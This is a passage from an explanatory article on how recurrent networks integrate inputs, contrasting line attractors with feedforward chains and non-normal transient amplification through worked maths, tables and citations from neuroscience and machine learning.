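# Non-normal and transient alternatives to line attractors in recurrent networks

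## What does it mean for a recurrent network to integrate along a line attractor?

A recurrent neural network is a collection of simple units whose activities at any moment make up the network's *state*. A fixed rule determines each new state from the previous state and the current input. Because each state depends on the one before it, an input can go on affecting the network long after it has ended. Neuroscientists use such networks to model brain circuits, and engineers have used them to process text and other sequences.

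One basic task for a recurrent network is *integration*, keeping a running sum of its inputs. The brain circuit that controls gaze sums eye-velocity commands to get an eye position. A program that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable can sum the evidence from each review's words. The usual explanation for integration is a *line attractor*, a continuous line of states. When no input arrives, the network stays at its current point on the line. Inputs move it along the line, and its position represents the sum so far.

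Other mechanisms can produce the same output for a limited time without a line attractor. The arithmetic of a single unit shows why they are easy to confuse with one.

### One unit

Take a unit with activity $x$, input $u$ and a connection of strength $w$ back to itself:

$$x(t+1) = w\,x(t) + u(t).$$

If the unit starts at zero, applying the rule $T$ times gives

$$x(T) = u(T-1) + w\,u(T-2) + w^2\,u(T-3) + \dots + w^{T-1}u(0).$$

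The unit multiplies each input by $w$ at every step after it arrives. At $w = 1$, inputs keep their original size and $x$ is their exact sum. At $w = 0.99$, the unit leaks, so only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of an input remains after 100 steps. At $w = 1.01$, an input grows to 2.7 times its original size after 100 steps and continues to grow without limit.

The table shows the unit's activity when the input is 1 at every step, so the correct sum equals the number of steps.

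| Feedback $w$ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100.0 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170.5 | about 2.1 million |

After ten steps, each of the three units' outputs is either correct or off by about 5%, and a little noise would hide the difference. After a thousand steps, the outputs are unmistakably different. A claim that a network integrates therefore needs a *horizon*, the length of time over which the network was trained, observed or tested.

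The *time constant* of the leak is the time activity takes to decay to about 37% of its starting size with no other input. For this unit it is $1/|\ln w|$ steps, which is 99.5 steps at $w = 0.99$, 1.4 steps at $w = 0.5$, and infinite at $w = 1$.

Models of neurons usually run in continuous time, and there the same idea looks slightly different. Kleinfeld (2022), in *Linear recurrent networks*, a set of lecture notes, starts from a cell whose firing rate $r$ decays with a time constant $\tau_0$ and adds feedback of strength $W$:

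$$\tau_0 \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + W r + I(t).$$

Collecting the two terms in $r$ shows that the rate now decays with time constant $\tau_0/(1-W)$. If $\tau_0$ is 100 milliseconds, feedback of $W=0.99$ stretches the time constant to 10 seconds, and $W=1.01$ makes the cell unstable. At $W=1$ the feedback exactly cancels the decay, and the rate becomes the integral of the input.

The eigenvalue that marks integration depends on a paper's convention. It is 1 if eigenvalues describe the next state and 0 if they describe the rate of change, since $-1 + W$ vanishes at $W = 1$. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), for instance, looks for eigenvalues near 0 when it searches trained networks for slow directions.

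### Many units

With many units the state $x$ is a vector, and the update rule is some function $F$, usually nonlinear: $x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t))$. A *fixed point* is a state $x^*$ that reproduces itself when the input is zero, $x^* = F(x^*, 0)$. Close to a fixed point, a small displacement $\Delta x$ follows an approximately linear rule,

$$\Delta x(t+1) \approx J\,\Delta x(t) + B\,u(t).$$

The matrix $J$ is the *Jacobian*. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in unit $i$'s next activity per small change in unit $j$'s current activity. The matrix $B$ contains the corresponding changes per small change in each input. In a linear network, $J$ is the matrix of connection weights and is the same at every network state.

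The Jacobian mixes the units together, but certain patterns of activity pass through it unmixed. If $J r = \lambda r$, then the pattern $r$ comes out of each step multiplied by the number $\lambda$, its *eigenvalue*, and otherwise unchanged. Such a pattern behaves exactly like the single unit above with $w = \lambda$, and its time constant is $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ steps. (An eigenvalue can be a complex number, in which case the activity also rotates between two patterns as it grows or shrinks.)

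A linear network has a line attractor when one eigenvalue equals 1 and all the others are well below 1 in size. The pattern with eigenvalue 1 spans a line of fixed points, so a displacement along that line persists, while a displacement off it decays.

Kleinfeld builds a two-neuron case that is small enough to check by hand. Two units excite themselves and inhibit each other. If the second eigenvalue is to be 0.2, the weights are

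$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

(The notes print $(1-\lambda)/2$ on the diagonal for this case, but their general formula gives $(1+\lambda)/2$, here 0.6, and only that version has an eigenvalue of 1.) The pattern $(1,-1)$ stays unchanged, while $(1,1)$ shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. If the network starts at $(1,0)$, with only the first unit active, the next states are $(0.6,-0.4)$, $(0.52,-0.48)$ and $(0.504,-0.496)$, and they converge to $(0.5,-0.5)$. The network keeps the difference between the two units and discards their average, so it sums the difference between its two inputs over time.

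The other eigenvalues need to be small so that activity off the line decays back to it. If every eigenvalue were 1, each unit would keep its own perfect sum and every state would be a fixed point. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, point out that such a system could integrate but would have no robustness to noise, because random disturbances would accumulate along with the signal. The line would also not be an attractor, which they define as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow.

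In the two-neuron example the weights are symmetric, and the pattern that persists is also the pattern to which the network is most sensitive. In general the two come apart. The *right eigenvector* $r$ is the pattern that persists or decays as a unit, and the *left eigenvector* $\ell$ measures how much of an input enters that pattern. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used this decomposition on networks trained to classify reviews. The effect of an input $u$ after it has passed through $k$ further steps is

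$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,(\ell_a^{\top} B u),$$

a sum over all the patterns $a$, provided that the Jacobian has a full set of eigenvectors. Reading from the right: the input arrives through $B$, the left eigenvector turns it into a single number, and that number sets the size of the right eigenvector's pattern, which then shrinks or persists according to $\lambda_a^k$.

A second pair of units makes the difference concrete. Let

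$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. The line of fixed points is the axis of the first unit, $r = (1,0)$, but the left eigenvector for eigenvalue 1 is $\ell = (1,1)$. An input of $(0,1)$ is orthogonal to the line, but the state moves from $(0,1)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.75,0.25)$ and approaches $(1,0)$, so the whole input ends up on the line. An input of $(1,-1)$ has a component along the line but decays to zero, because $\ell \cdot (1,-1) = 0$. Orthogonal projection onto the line would predict the wrong outcome for both inputs.

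In a nonlinear network the fixed points may lie along a curve $x^*(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the position along it. Every point on the curve satisfies $F(x^*(\theta),0) = x^*(\theta)$, and differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives $J\,\frac{dx^*}{d\theta} = \frac{dx^*}{d\theta}$. So at each point the tangent to the curve is an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue 1. Finding an eigenvalue of 1 at a single fixed point suggests a line of fixed points but does not prove that one exists. For example, the rule $x(t+1) = x(t) - x(t)^3$ has slope 1 at zero, but zero is its only fixed point, and every small displacement decays slowly back to zero.

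No physical or numerically trained network meets these conditions exactly. Seung's *Learning Continuous Attractors in Recurrent Networks* cautions that a continuous attractor is an idealization and compares it to a trough. If the bottom of the trough is perfectly level, a ball can rest anywhere along it. If the bottom is slightly imperfect, the ball drifts slowly along it but still rolls quickly down the sides. Similarly, an *approximate line attractor* is a line along which the state drifts much more slowly than it returns to the line when displaced. How much slower the drift must be depends on the horizon.

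### Holding the eyes still

The best-known proposal for a line attractor in the brain concerns gaze. People can keep their eyes steady in the dark for about 20 seconds, which Kleinfeld puts at nearly two orders of magnitude longer than the time constant of a single cell. David Robinson had proposed that a circuit integrates the signals that move the eyes. *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (Seung, 1996) reinterpreted existing recordings from this circuit, the neural integrator of the brainstem and cerebellum, as evidence for an "attractor hypothesis", in which the persistent patterns of firing form an attractive line of fixed points, one for each horizontal eye position. A brief velocity command moves the state along the line, and when the command stops, the state remains at its new point and the eye holds the corresponding position.

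Positive feedback holds the state in place by offsetting the cells' tendency to fall back to a baseline rate, but the feedback has to be almost exactly right. This is the *fine-tuning problem*. If feedback falls short of 1 by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the network's time constant is $\tau_0/\varepsilon$, where $\tau_0$ is the cells' own time constant, so every tenfold gain in memory needs a tenfold gain in precision. MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011), in *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, cite a tolerance of 1% for the eye-position circuit, which matches the ratio of a 100-millisecond cell time constant to a 10-second network time constant. For a linear integrator with the same cells to lose less than a tenth of its stored value in 20 seconds, the error in the feedback would have to stay below about 0.05%.

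Real neurons respond nonlinearly, which complicates the tuning. *Stability of the Memory Eye Position in a Recurrent Network of Conductance-Based Model Neurons* describes a more biophysical model in which the tuning must also make the neurons' firing thresholds and the saturation of their synapses compensate for each other. The tuned network had a one-dimensional set of states with very small drift, which approximates the ideal line.

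One response is that the brain keeps retuning the circuit. *Plasticity and tuning by visual feedback of the stability of a neural integrator* presents the hypothesis that an error signal from outside the circuit guides this retuning. Experiments in goldfish give this hypothesis some support. Rotating the visual surroundings at a velocity proportional to the fish's eye position could make the integrator leaky or unstable, depending on the direction of rotation, and normal vision gradually restored it. MacNeil and Eliasmith devised a learning rule that uses small corrective eye movements as the error signal, and in their simulations it held the eyes at least as steadily as weights computed by linear optimization. However, retuning may itself be unstable. In *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation*, Alemi, Aksay and Goldman (2025) modelled a cerebellum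 that learns quickly and then transfers the correction to the integrator. They could guarantee stable learning only when the integrator's weights changed no faster than the cerebellum's.

Even if a line attractor is the right kind of model for the oculomotor integrator, eye-position data do not determine its details. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, found a large family of line-attractor models that differ in the balance of excitation and inhibition.

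### Trained networks and other ways to keep a sum

Artificial networks also face the tuning problem, but the training algorithm adjusts their weights. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out how this happens when a linear network learns by gradient descent to reproduce a leaky sum of random noise. From small initial weights, training first aligns the input weights with the output weights. A single eigenvalue then separates from the rest and grows towards the value required for the task. In one case, the target leaks at a rate of 0.2 per unit time constant, and the eigenvalue grows towards 0.8. Bordelon and colleagues call the trained network a "detuned line attractor".

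That is good evidence that training *can* produce the textbook mechanism under favourable conditions, with linear units, small starting weights and a target that is itself a leaky integrator. With large starting weights, they describe training that quickly changes the network's response to input but leaves its recurrent dynamics roughly as they were. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports that separate nonlinear networks trained on the same logical or memory task ended up with different dynamics. Their weight matrices were generally *non-normal*, meaning they lacked a full set of mutually orthogonal eigenvectors.

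There are four main alternatives to a line attractor:

- In a *feedforward chain*, an input sets off one activity pattern, which drives the next and then dies away, and an output that adds up all the patterns stays level until activity reaches the end of the chain.
- In *non-normal amplification*, overlapping patterns feed one another so that activity grows for a while and outlasts what the eigenvalues alone would suggest, although all of it eventually decays.
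- A *ghost* is the slow region left behind when a small change of parameters has destroyed a fixed point or a continuous attractor, and a state that creeps through it can look stationary for the length of a trial.
- A *limit cycle* is an isolated closed orbit that the network repeats indefinitely, and if one lap takes long enough, the position on the orbit can carry a memory through the trial.

Any of these alternatives may match a line attractor's output on inputs no longer than those used in training, but they behave differently on longer ones. Suppose a line attractor and a chain of 100 patterns with an equally weighted output both receive a 1 at every step. Both outputs reach 100 at step 100. At step 200 the line attractor's output is 200, but the chain's is still 100 because each new input enters as an old one falls off the end. Near a ghost, the state eventually escapes even if the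 input stops, and on a limit cycle the output starts to repeat. These differences matter when, for example, a network trained on 200-word reviews is used on 2,000-word documents.

The mechanisms also respond differently to disturbances. If the state of a line attractor is pushed after the last input has ended, the part of the push along the line persists and the rest decays. In a chain, the push travels onward and vanishes, sooner if it lands on a late pattern than on an early one. A non-normal network can amplify a small push before it decays, and a push towards the exit of a ghost shortens how long the memory lasts. On a limit cycle, a push along the orbit shifts the timing of every later lap and a push off the orbit decays. This response has the same two parts as that of a line attractor, but the state on a limit cycle keeps moving when there is no input.

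## How can a chain of activity patterns integrate without a persistent state?

A line attractor stores a running total of its input by holding the network's state constant. Goldman (2009), in *Memory without Feedback in a Neural Network*, showed that a network can also store this total while its state keeps changing. Activity passes down a feedforward chain of patterns, in which no pattern drives itself or an earlier one. Each pattern grows as the one before it fades, so their summed activity stays constant.

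Integration by a feedforward chain went against the usual view. In *Integration as sequence detection in a feedforward neural integrator*, a conference abstract that preceded the full paper, Goldman (2007) noted that all existing network models of neural integration relied on feedback among neurons.

### From a pulse to a level output

Take $N$ units in a row, which we can call stages. Each has the time constant $\tau$ of a single cell. The input $I(t)$ reaches only the first stage, and every other stage receives the activity of the stage before it:

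$$\tau \frac{dr_1}{dt} = -r_1 + I(t), \qquad \tau \frac{dr_k}{dt} = -r_k + r_{k-1} \quad (k = 2, \dots, N).$$

Suppose a brief pulse at time zero raises the first stage to 1 and no more input follows. The first stage then decays as $r_1 = e^{-t/\tau}$. The activity of a later stage at time $t$ is everything it has received so far, with each contribution reduced by the decay since it arrived:

$$r_k(t) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^t e^{-(t-s)/\tau}\, r_{k-1}(s)\, ds.$$

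For the second stage, the two exponentials multiply to give $e^{-t/\tau}$, which comes out of the integral and leaves $t/\tau$. So $r_2 = (t/\tau)\,e^{-t/\tau}$. Each further stage integrates the power of $t$ once more, and the general result is

$$r_k(t) = \frac{(t/\tau)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\, e^{-t/\tau}.$$

Stage $k$ peaks at time $(k-1)\tau$. All the responses have the same area, but the later ones are lower and broader. If $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds, stage 10 peaks at 90 milliseconds with a height of 0.13, and stage 100 peaks at 990 milliseconds with a height of 0.04.

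Now let the output be the plain sum $S = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N$. Adding up the $N$ equations cancels nearly everything, because the activity that stage $k$ loses through decay equals the drive that it supplies to stage $k+1$. Only the last stage has no successor, which leaves

$$\tau \frac{dS}{dt} = I(t) - r_N(t).$$

The sum is therefore an exact integral of the input (divided by $\tau$) while the last stage is silent. This holds for any input, not just a pulse. When activity reaches the end of the chain, it drops out of the sum.

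For the single pulse, the sum is

$$S(t) = e^{-t/\tau}\left(1 + \frac{t}{\tau} + \frac{(t/\tau)^2}{2!} + \dots + \frac{(t/\tau)^{N-1}}{(N-1)!}\right).$$

The bracket contains the first $N$ terms of the series for $e^{t/\tau}$. While $t$ is well below $N\tau$, the missing terms are negligible and the product is close to 1. (The expression is also the probability that a Poisson variable with mean $t/\tau$ is less than $N$, so most statistics software can evaluate it.)

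The table compares two chains with the same total length of 1 second and a single leaky unit whose time constant is 1 second.

| Output after a unit pulse | 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stages, $\tau$ = 10 ms | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 10 stages, $\tau$ = 100 ms | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| One unit, time constant 1 s | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The leaky unit starts losing its memory immediately. The chain of 100 stages keeps almost all of its memory for 0.8 seconds, then loses it within about 0.4 seconds. The chain of ten stages loses its memory much more gradually, because the time at which activity leaves a chain has a spread of about $\sqrt{N}\,\tau$, which is 0.1 seconds for 100 stages and 0.32 seconds for ten.

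A chain needs more stages to hold a value for longer. For example, to hold the eyes still for 20 seconds and retain 98% of the signal at the end, it would need about 230 cells with 100-millisecond time constants. A line attractor can do this with very few of the same cells if its feedback is accurate enough.

The stages need not form a single file. In a feedforward network with many branches, an input can reach the output along many pathways, some through two units and some through twenty. Let $b$ be the vector of input weights, $W$ the matrix of connections and $c$ the vector of output weights. After a unit pulse the output is

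$$y(t) = \sum_{k} \left(c^\top W^{k-1} b\right) \frac{(t/\tau)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\, e^{-t/\tau}.$$

The number in brackets is the combined strength of all pathways that pass through exactly $k$ units. It multiplies the response of the $k$th stage of a simple chain, so Goldman could reduce the whole network to one chain. If the combined strengths are all 1 up to $k = N$, the output is level for about $N\tau$. Other strengths produce other time courses. For instance, strengths that increase with $k$ make the output ramp up after the pulse.

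The same formula applies to a single unit with feedback $w$. Its pathway strengths are $1, w, w^2, \dots$, because each trip around the loop counts as one more stage. In this sense, a line attractor is an infinitely long chain with $w = 1$.

The output can also be a unit inside the network. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, built a chain in which every stage also connects directly to the last one. The last stage sums the activity of the others, with a lag of about $\tau$. Its activity persists even though the network has no backward connections, so steady firing in a recorded neuron during a delay is not by itself evidence of feedback.

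### A chain inside recurrent wiring

In a literal chain, the mechanism is visible in the wiring diagram. But the stages can also be patterns of activity spread over all the neurons, which makes the wiring look thoroughly recurrent. Goldman constructs such a network in the lecture slides *The Challenge of Constructing a Robust Short-Term Memory Network* by applying a rotation to a chain of three units, so that each original unit becomes a combination of the new ones.

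A particular rotation makes the arithmetic easy. Let $T$ be the connection matrix of the chain and let the columns of $Q$ be three mutually orthogonal patterns of length 1:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Q = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = Q T Q^\top = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -4 & 2 & 5 \\ 5 & 2 & -4 \\ 2 & 8 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

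In $W$, every unit connects to every unit, including itself. Suppose the network runs in discrete time, $x(t+1) = W x(t)$, and an input leaves it in the state $(2, 2, -1)$, which is three times the first pattern. The next states are $(-1, 2, 2)$, $(2, -1, 2)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$. The total activity of the three units is 3, 3, 3 and then 0, so a readout that sums their activity holds the input for three steps and then loses it.

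This is a *functionally feedforward network*, meaning that its wiring is recurrent but its patterns drive one another in a chain. The chain is hard to see in individual units. The first unit's activity is 2, −1, 2 and 0, with no single peak at its own place in the sequence. Goldman had already warned in *Integration as sequence detection in a feedforward neural integrator* that real neurons would generally mix the responses of different stages, and that an observer might not recognize the chain.

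One can recover the chain from $W$ by reversing the construction. Every square matrix has a *Schur form*, $W = QTQ^\top$, in which the columns of $Q$ are orthogonal patterns of length 1 and $T$ is triangular. (If some eigenvalues are complex, $Q$ must be complex too, or $T$ must have small two-by-two blocks on its diagonal.) The diagonal of $T$ contains the eigenvalues, which measure how strongly each pattern sustains itself. The entries on one side of the diagonal measure how strongly each pattern drives later ones. The entries on the other side are zero, so no pattern drives an earlier one.

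If $W$ is normal, then $T$ is diagonal and the patterns do not affect one another. In the three-unit network, the diagonal of $T$ is zero and all the activity passes between patterns.

Eigenvectors cannot describe this chain. The three-unit network has only one eigenvector direction, the final pattern $(2, -1, 2)$, so it cannot be decomposed into independently decaying patterns like those in the previous section. *Extracting functionally feedforward networks from a population of spiking neurons* makes the same point about recorded data, where an ordinary eigenvalue decomposition can find recurrent patterns but not feedforward ones.

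The eigenvalues of $W$ are all zero. In a discrete-time chain of $N$ stages, any starting activity is gone after $N$ steps without new input, so $W^N = 0$. If $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $\lambda^N v = W^N v = 0$. Since $v$ is nonzero, $\lambda$ must be zero.

In continuous time, each unit also has its own decay, and the eigenvalues of the dynamics are all $-1/\tau$. These eigenvalues determine how fast activity eventually decays, but the powers of $t$ in the stage responses can delay that decay for a long time. With $\tau = 10$ milliseconds and 100 stages, the chain's output is still at 98% after 800 milliseconds, even though reading the eigenvalues as time constants would imply that the chain forgets its input within a few tens of milliseconds.

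*Extracting functionally feedforward networks* uses the Schur form to estimate how feedforward a network is. The measure is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of $T$, divided by the sum of all its squared entries. It is 1 for the three-unit network and 0 for any symmetric network. The earlier two-unit example,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

is already triangular, so its share is $0.25/1.5$, or about 17%, although it has a true line attractor. A high share doesn't guarantee a long memory either. Two units with a single connection from one to the other also score 1, and they hold an input for only two steps.

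The links in a Schur form can also depend on the order of its patterns. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, which applies the method to decision-making, cautions that the form is not unique and that the patterns can appear in a different order. In the two-unit example, with the patterns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the decaying pattern feeds the persistent one with strength 0.5. With the equally valid patterns $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the link runs in the opposite direction, from the pattern with eigenvalue 1 to the pattern with eigenvalue 0.5. The eigenvalues, the strength of the link and the share of 17% are the same in both descriptions. An unbroken chain like the three-unit network does not have this ambiguity, because its Schur patterns are unique apart from their signs.

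Goldman's argument for chains in the brain rests on the variety of firing patterns. The slides show five prefrontal neurons that Batuev and colleagues recorded during a delay task, each with a different time course. In a line attractor network, the firing of all the neurons decays slowly and in a similar way, because the strong coupling that provides the feedback also links their activity. The slides also show "time cells" from the rat hippocampus, which fire one after another during a delay, much like the stages of a chain. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* reports that feedforward networks can reproduce firing patterns that attractor models do not easily produce.

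These recordings are evidence against a network whose *only* lasting activity is a single fixed pattern, but they are weaker evidence against a line attractor. In a network with an eigenvalue of 1 and several slowly decaying patterns, neurons have varied time courses while the sum stays on the line. We also can't tell from sequential firing whether the wiring is feedforward or recurrent. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) still list stable attractor states and functionally feedforward sequences as competing accounts of working memory.

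### Do chains tolerate mistuning better?

The fine-tuning problem is the main objection to line attractors, so a mechanism that avoided it would have an advantage. Qian and colleagues state that functionally feedforward networks are "more robust to mistuning of synaptic strengths" than line attractors. But Goldman reports in a 2007 abstract that, for uniform changes in all the weights, the chain's robustness is only "similar to that of linear recurrent networks".

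A chain in discrete time settles what happens under uniform changes. Let the input enter the first stage with weight 1, and let every link have weight $w$:

$$x_1(t+1) = u(t), \qquad x_k(t+1) = w\,x_{k-1}(t).$$

An input that arrived $j$ steps before the most recent one has crossed $j$ links, so it now has size $w^j$. Starting from zero, the summed output at time $T$ is

$$y(T) = u(T-1) + w\,u(T-2) + \dots + w^{T-1}u(0) \quad \text{for } T \le N.$$

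This is exactly the output of the single unit with feedback $w$ from the previous section. A 1% error therefore distorts the output equally in both networks during the first $N$ steps, whatever the input. The outputs differ only after that, because the chain retains no input older than $N$ steps.

The next table repeats the earlier test, with an input of 1 at every step, and adds a chain of 100 stages.

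| Weight $w$ | Both, after 10 steps | Both, after 100 steps | Single unit, after 1,000 steps | Chain, after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100.0 | 63.4 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170.5 | about 2.1 million | 170.5 |

In continuous time the match is very close rather than exact. A chain with link weight $w$ responds to a pulse with

$$S(t) = e^{-(1-w)t/\tau} \times P\big(\text{Poisson}(wt/\tau) < N\big).$$

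The first factor is the response of a single unit with feedback $w$, which has time constant $\tau/(1-w)$. The second factor stays near 1 until activity reaches the end of the chain. Goldman's abstract describes the same behaviour. Weights that are too small make the stored value decay exponentially, and weights that are too large make it grow exponentially until the signals begin to leave the network.

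The chain has one advantage because signals eventually leave it. With $w = 1.01$ and 100 stages, no input can grow beyond $1.01^{99} \approx 2.7$ times its original size, while in the single unit it grows without limit. Qian and colleagues' contrast is fair if it refers to this runaway growth. But the chain limits only the effect of each input, not the error in a sum that keeps growing. After 1,000 steps the correct sum is 1,000, but even the perfectly tuned chain outputs 100, no better than the leaky unit.

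Goldman's slides also compare how precisely the two networks must be tuned, under the heading "Improvement in Required Precision of Tuning". To keep a stored value within 5% for 2 seconds, a line attractor needs a decay lasting about 10 seconds, whereas a chain needs one of only 2 seconds. The 10-second figure is, if anything, too low, because an exponential with that time constant falls by 18% in 2 seconds. Keeping it within 5% on either side of a central value requires a time constant of about 20 seconds.

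A chain whose output is an unweighted sum needs links as accurate as the feedback in a line attractor made of the same cells. With 100-millisecond cells, a line attractor needs $1 - w$ to be no more than 0.5% for a 20-second time constant. The chain's output decays by the same factor, $e^{-(1-w)t/\tau}$, so it has the same 0.5% limit. The chain's advantage is that its activity ends soon after it is no longer needed, whereas a line attractor that is accurate enough for 2 seconds still has more than a third of its activity after 20 seconds.

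The chain tolerates mistuned links if its output weights can change. If the links are too weak, multiplying stage $k$ by $w^{-(k-1)}$ at the output restores every input to its original size. For $w = 0.99$ and 100 stages, the output weights rise from 1 at the first stage to 2.7 at the last, and the sum is again exact for 100 steps. This works because an input's position in the chain depends on how long ago it arrived, so inputs of different ages can have different output weights. A single leaky unit cannot be corrected this way because its activity combines old and recent inputs into one number, and a larger output weight magnifies them all equally.

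This correction moves the tuning problem from the links to the output weights, which must match the actual value of $w$. If the output weights are set for $w = 0.99$ and the links drift to 0.98, the output again leaks by about 1% per step. The correction also amplifies noise in the late stages along with the signal.

Another remedy is to retune the links. Goldman's abstract proposes a *homeostatic* rule, in which each neuron scales its sensitivity or its incoming synapses until its average activity over time reaches a target. The rule suits a chain because all stages of a well-tuned chain have the same average activity. If every link is 1% too weak, the hundredth stage averages 37% of the first, so each neuron can detect the accumulated error from its own activity. The rule does not need an outside error signal, such as the visual feedback in the eye-movement models, but it does need an input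 whose average is not zero.

Real errors are unlikely to be the same at every link. If each link's weight is off by an independent 1% or so, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error after 99 links is about 10%. If every link were 1% too weak, the loss would be 63%. A line attractor whose feedback runs through many synapses also averages out independent errors, so this advantage is not specific to chains.

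In a functionally feedforward network, the effect of an error depends on whether it changes all the synapses or only one. Multiplying every entry of $W$ by 0.9 multiplies every link of the hidden chain by 0.9, and the three-unit network's total becomes 3, 2.7, 2.43 and 0. A single synapse, however, contributes to several links and also to the connections from later patterns to earlier ones, which are normally absent. If the first unit's connection to itself changes from $-4/9$ to $-3/9$, the total becomes 3, 3.22, 2.99 and 0.32. The activity no longer vanishes after the third pattern, because the error has given the chain some feedback.

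## What is non-normal amplification, and how is it measured?

A chain holds an input for far longer than its eigenvalues suggest because each pattern drives the next. Chains are an extreme case of networks whose eigenvectors are not orthogonal. In any such network, activity can pass between patterns, and its total size can grow for a while even though activity along every eigenvector decays. This growth is called *transient amplification*.

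### Growth before decay

A real matrix $A$ is *normal* if $AA^\top = A^\top A$, which is equivalent to having a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. Every symmetric matrix is normal.

The size of a state is its Euclidean length $\|x\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared activities. If the eigenvectors are orthogonal, the squared size is the sum of the squared components along them, by Pythagoras' theorem. In a stable network each component shrinks, so the total must shrink too. Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, point out that without orthogonality the squared size also contains cross terms, which can be negative. Components that cancel at the start can stop cancelling later, which makes the total grow.

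Two units are enough to see this happen. Let

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & k \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first unit decays at rate 1 and receives $k$ times the activity of the second, which decays at rate 2. The eigenvalues are $-1$ and $-2$ whatever the value of $k$. From the starting state $(0,1)$,

$$x_2 = e^{-2t}, \qquad x_1 = k\,(e^{-t} - e^{-2t}).$$

The first unit peaks when $e^{-t} = 1/2$, at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, where it reaches $k(1/2 - 1/4) = k/4$. With $k = 40$, an input of size 1 grows to 10. The activity stays above its starting size until about $t = 3.7$.

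With $k = 40$, the eigenvectors point along $(1,0)$ and $(-40,1)$, which lie within 1.5 degrees of the same line. The starting state is the sum of $(40,0)$ and $(-40,1)$, two large components that almost cancel, so its squared size is $1600 + 1601 - 3200 = 1$. By $t = \ln 2$, the slower component has shrunk to $(20,0)$ and the faster one to $(-10, 0.25)$, so the squared size is now $400 + 100 - 400$, or about 100. The state has grown because its two components shrink at different rates and no longer nearly cancel.

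Non-normality does not guarantee amplification. With $k = 2$, the eigenvectors are still far from orthogonal and the first unit still rises from 0 to 0.5, but the second unit falls fast enough that the total size never increases.

### Balanced excitation and inhibition

In the cortex, this kind of growth can come from strong excitation and strong inhibition that nearly cancel. *Balanced amplification* (Murphy and Miller, 2009) starts from the observation that spontaneous activity in cat visual cortex resembles the patterns that oriented stimuli evoke. This resemblance suggests that the circuit selectively amplifies certain patterns in unstructured input.

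Take one excitatory and one inhibitory population. The excitatory population sends weight $w$ to both, and the inhibitory one sends $-qw$ to both, with $q$ slightly above 1:

$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + Wr, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} w & -qw \\ w & -qw \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $W$ to the difference pattern $(1,-1)$, in which excitation exceeds inhibition, gives $w(1+q)\,(1,1)$. Applying it to the sum pattern $(1,1)$ gives $-w(q-1)\,(1,1)$. The recurrent wiring therefore contains a two-pattern chain, in which the difference pattern drives the sum pattern. A momentary excess of excitation raises the activity of both populations, and their joint activity then weakly suppresses itself.

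With $w = 4$ and $q = 1.1$, the difference pattern drives the sum pattern with strength 8.4, and the sum pattern feeds back on itself with strength $-0.4$. After a brief input to the difference pattern, the sum pattern peaks $0.84\tau$ later at 2.6 times the input's size. Under a steady input, the sum pattern settles at $8.4/1.4 = 6$ times the input.

A single self-exciting unit with feedback of $5/6$ could also reach a gain of 6, but its time constant would increase to $6\tau$. In the balanced circuit, no pattern decays more slowly than $\tau$. *Balanced amplification* therefore produces a large response without a slow one, which suits sensory cortex. *Active filtering*, a review of recurrent circuits in sensory cortex, notes that responses there end within a few tens of milliseconds of the stimulus. A circuit that keeps a sum needs activity that persists after the input ends.

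### When can a network code with transients?

Bondanelli and Ostojic asked when a network can represent a stimulus by the path its activity takes before settling. For this to be useful, the responses should be specific to the stimulus, robust to noise, and more distinct during the transient than at the steady state. The last condition matters because the steady state would otherwise identify the stimulus at least as well.

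Their test for amplification uses the symmetric part of the connection matrix, $W_S = (W + W^\top)/2$. With time in units of $\tau$, the relative growth rate of the activity's size is

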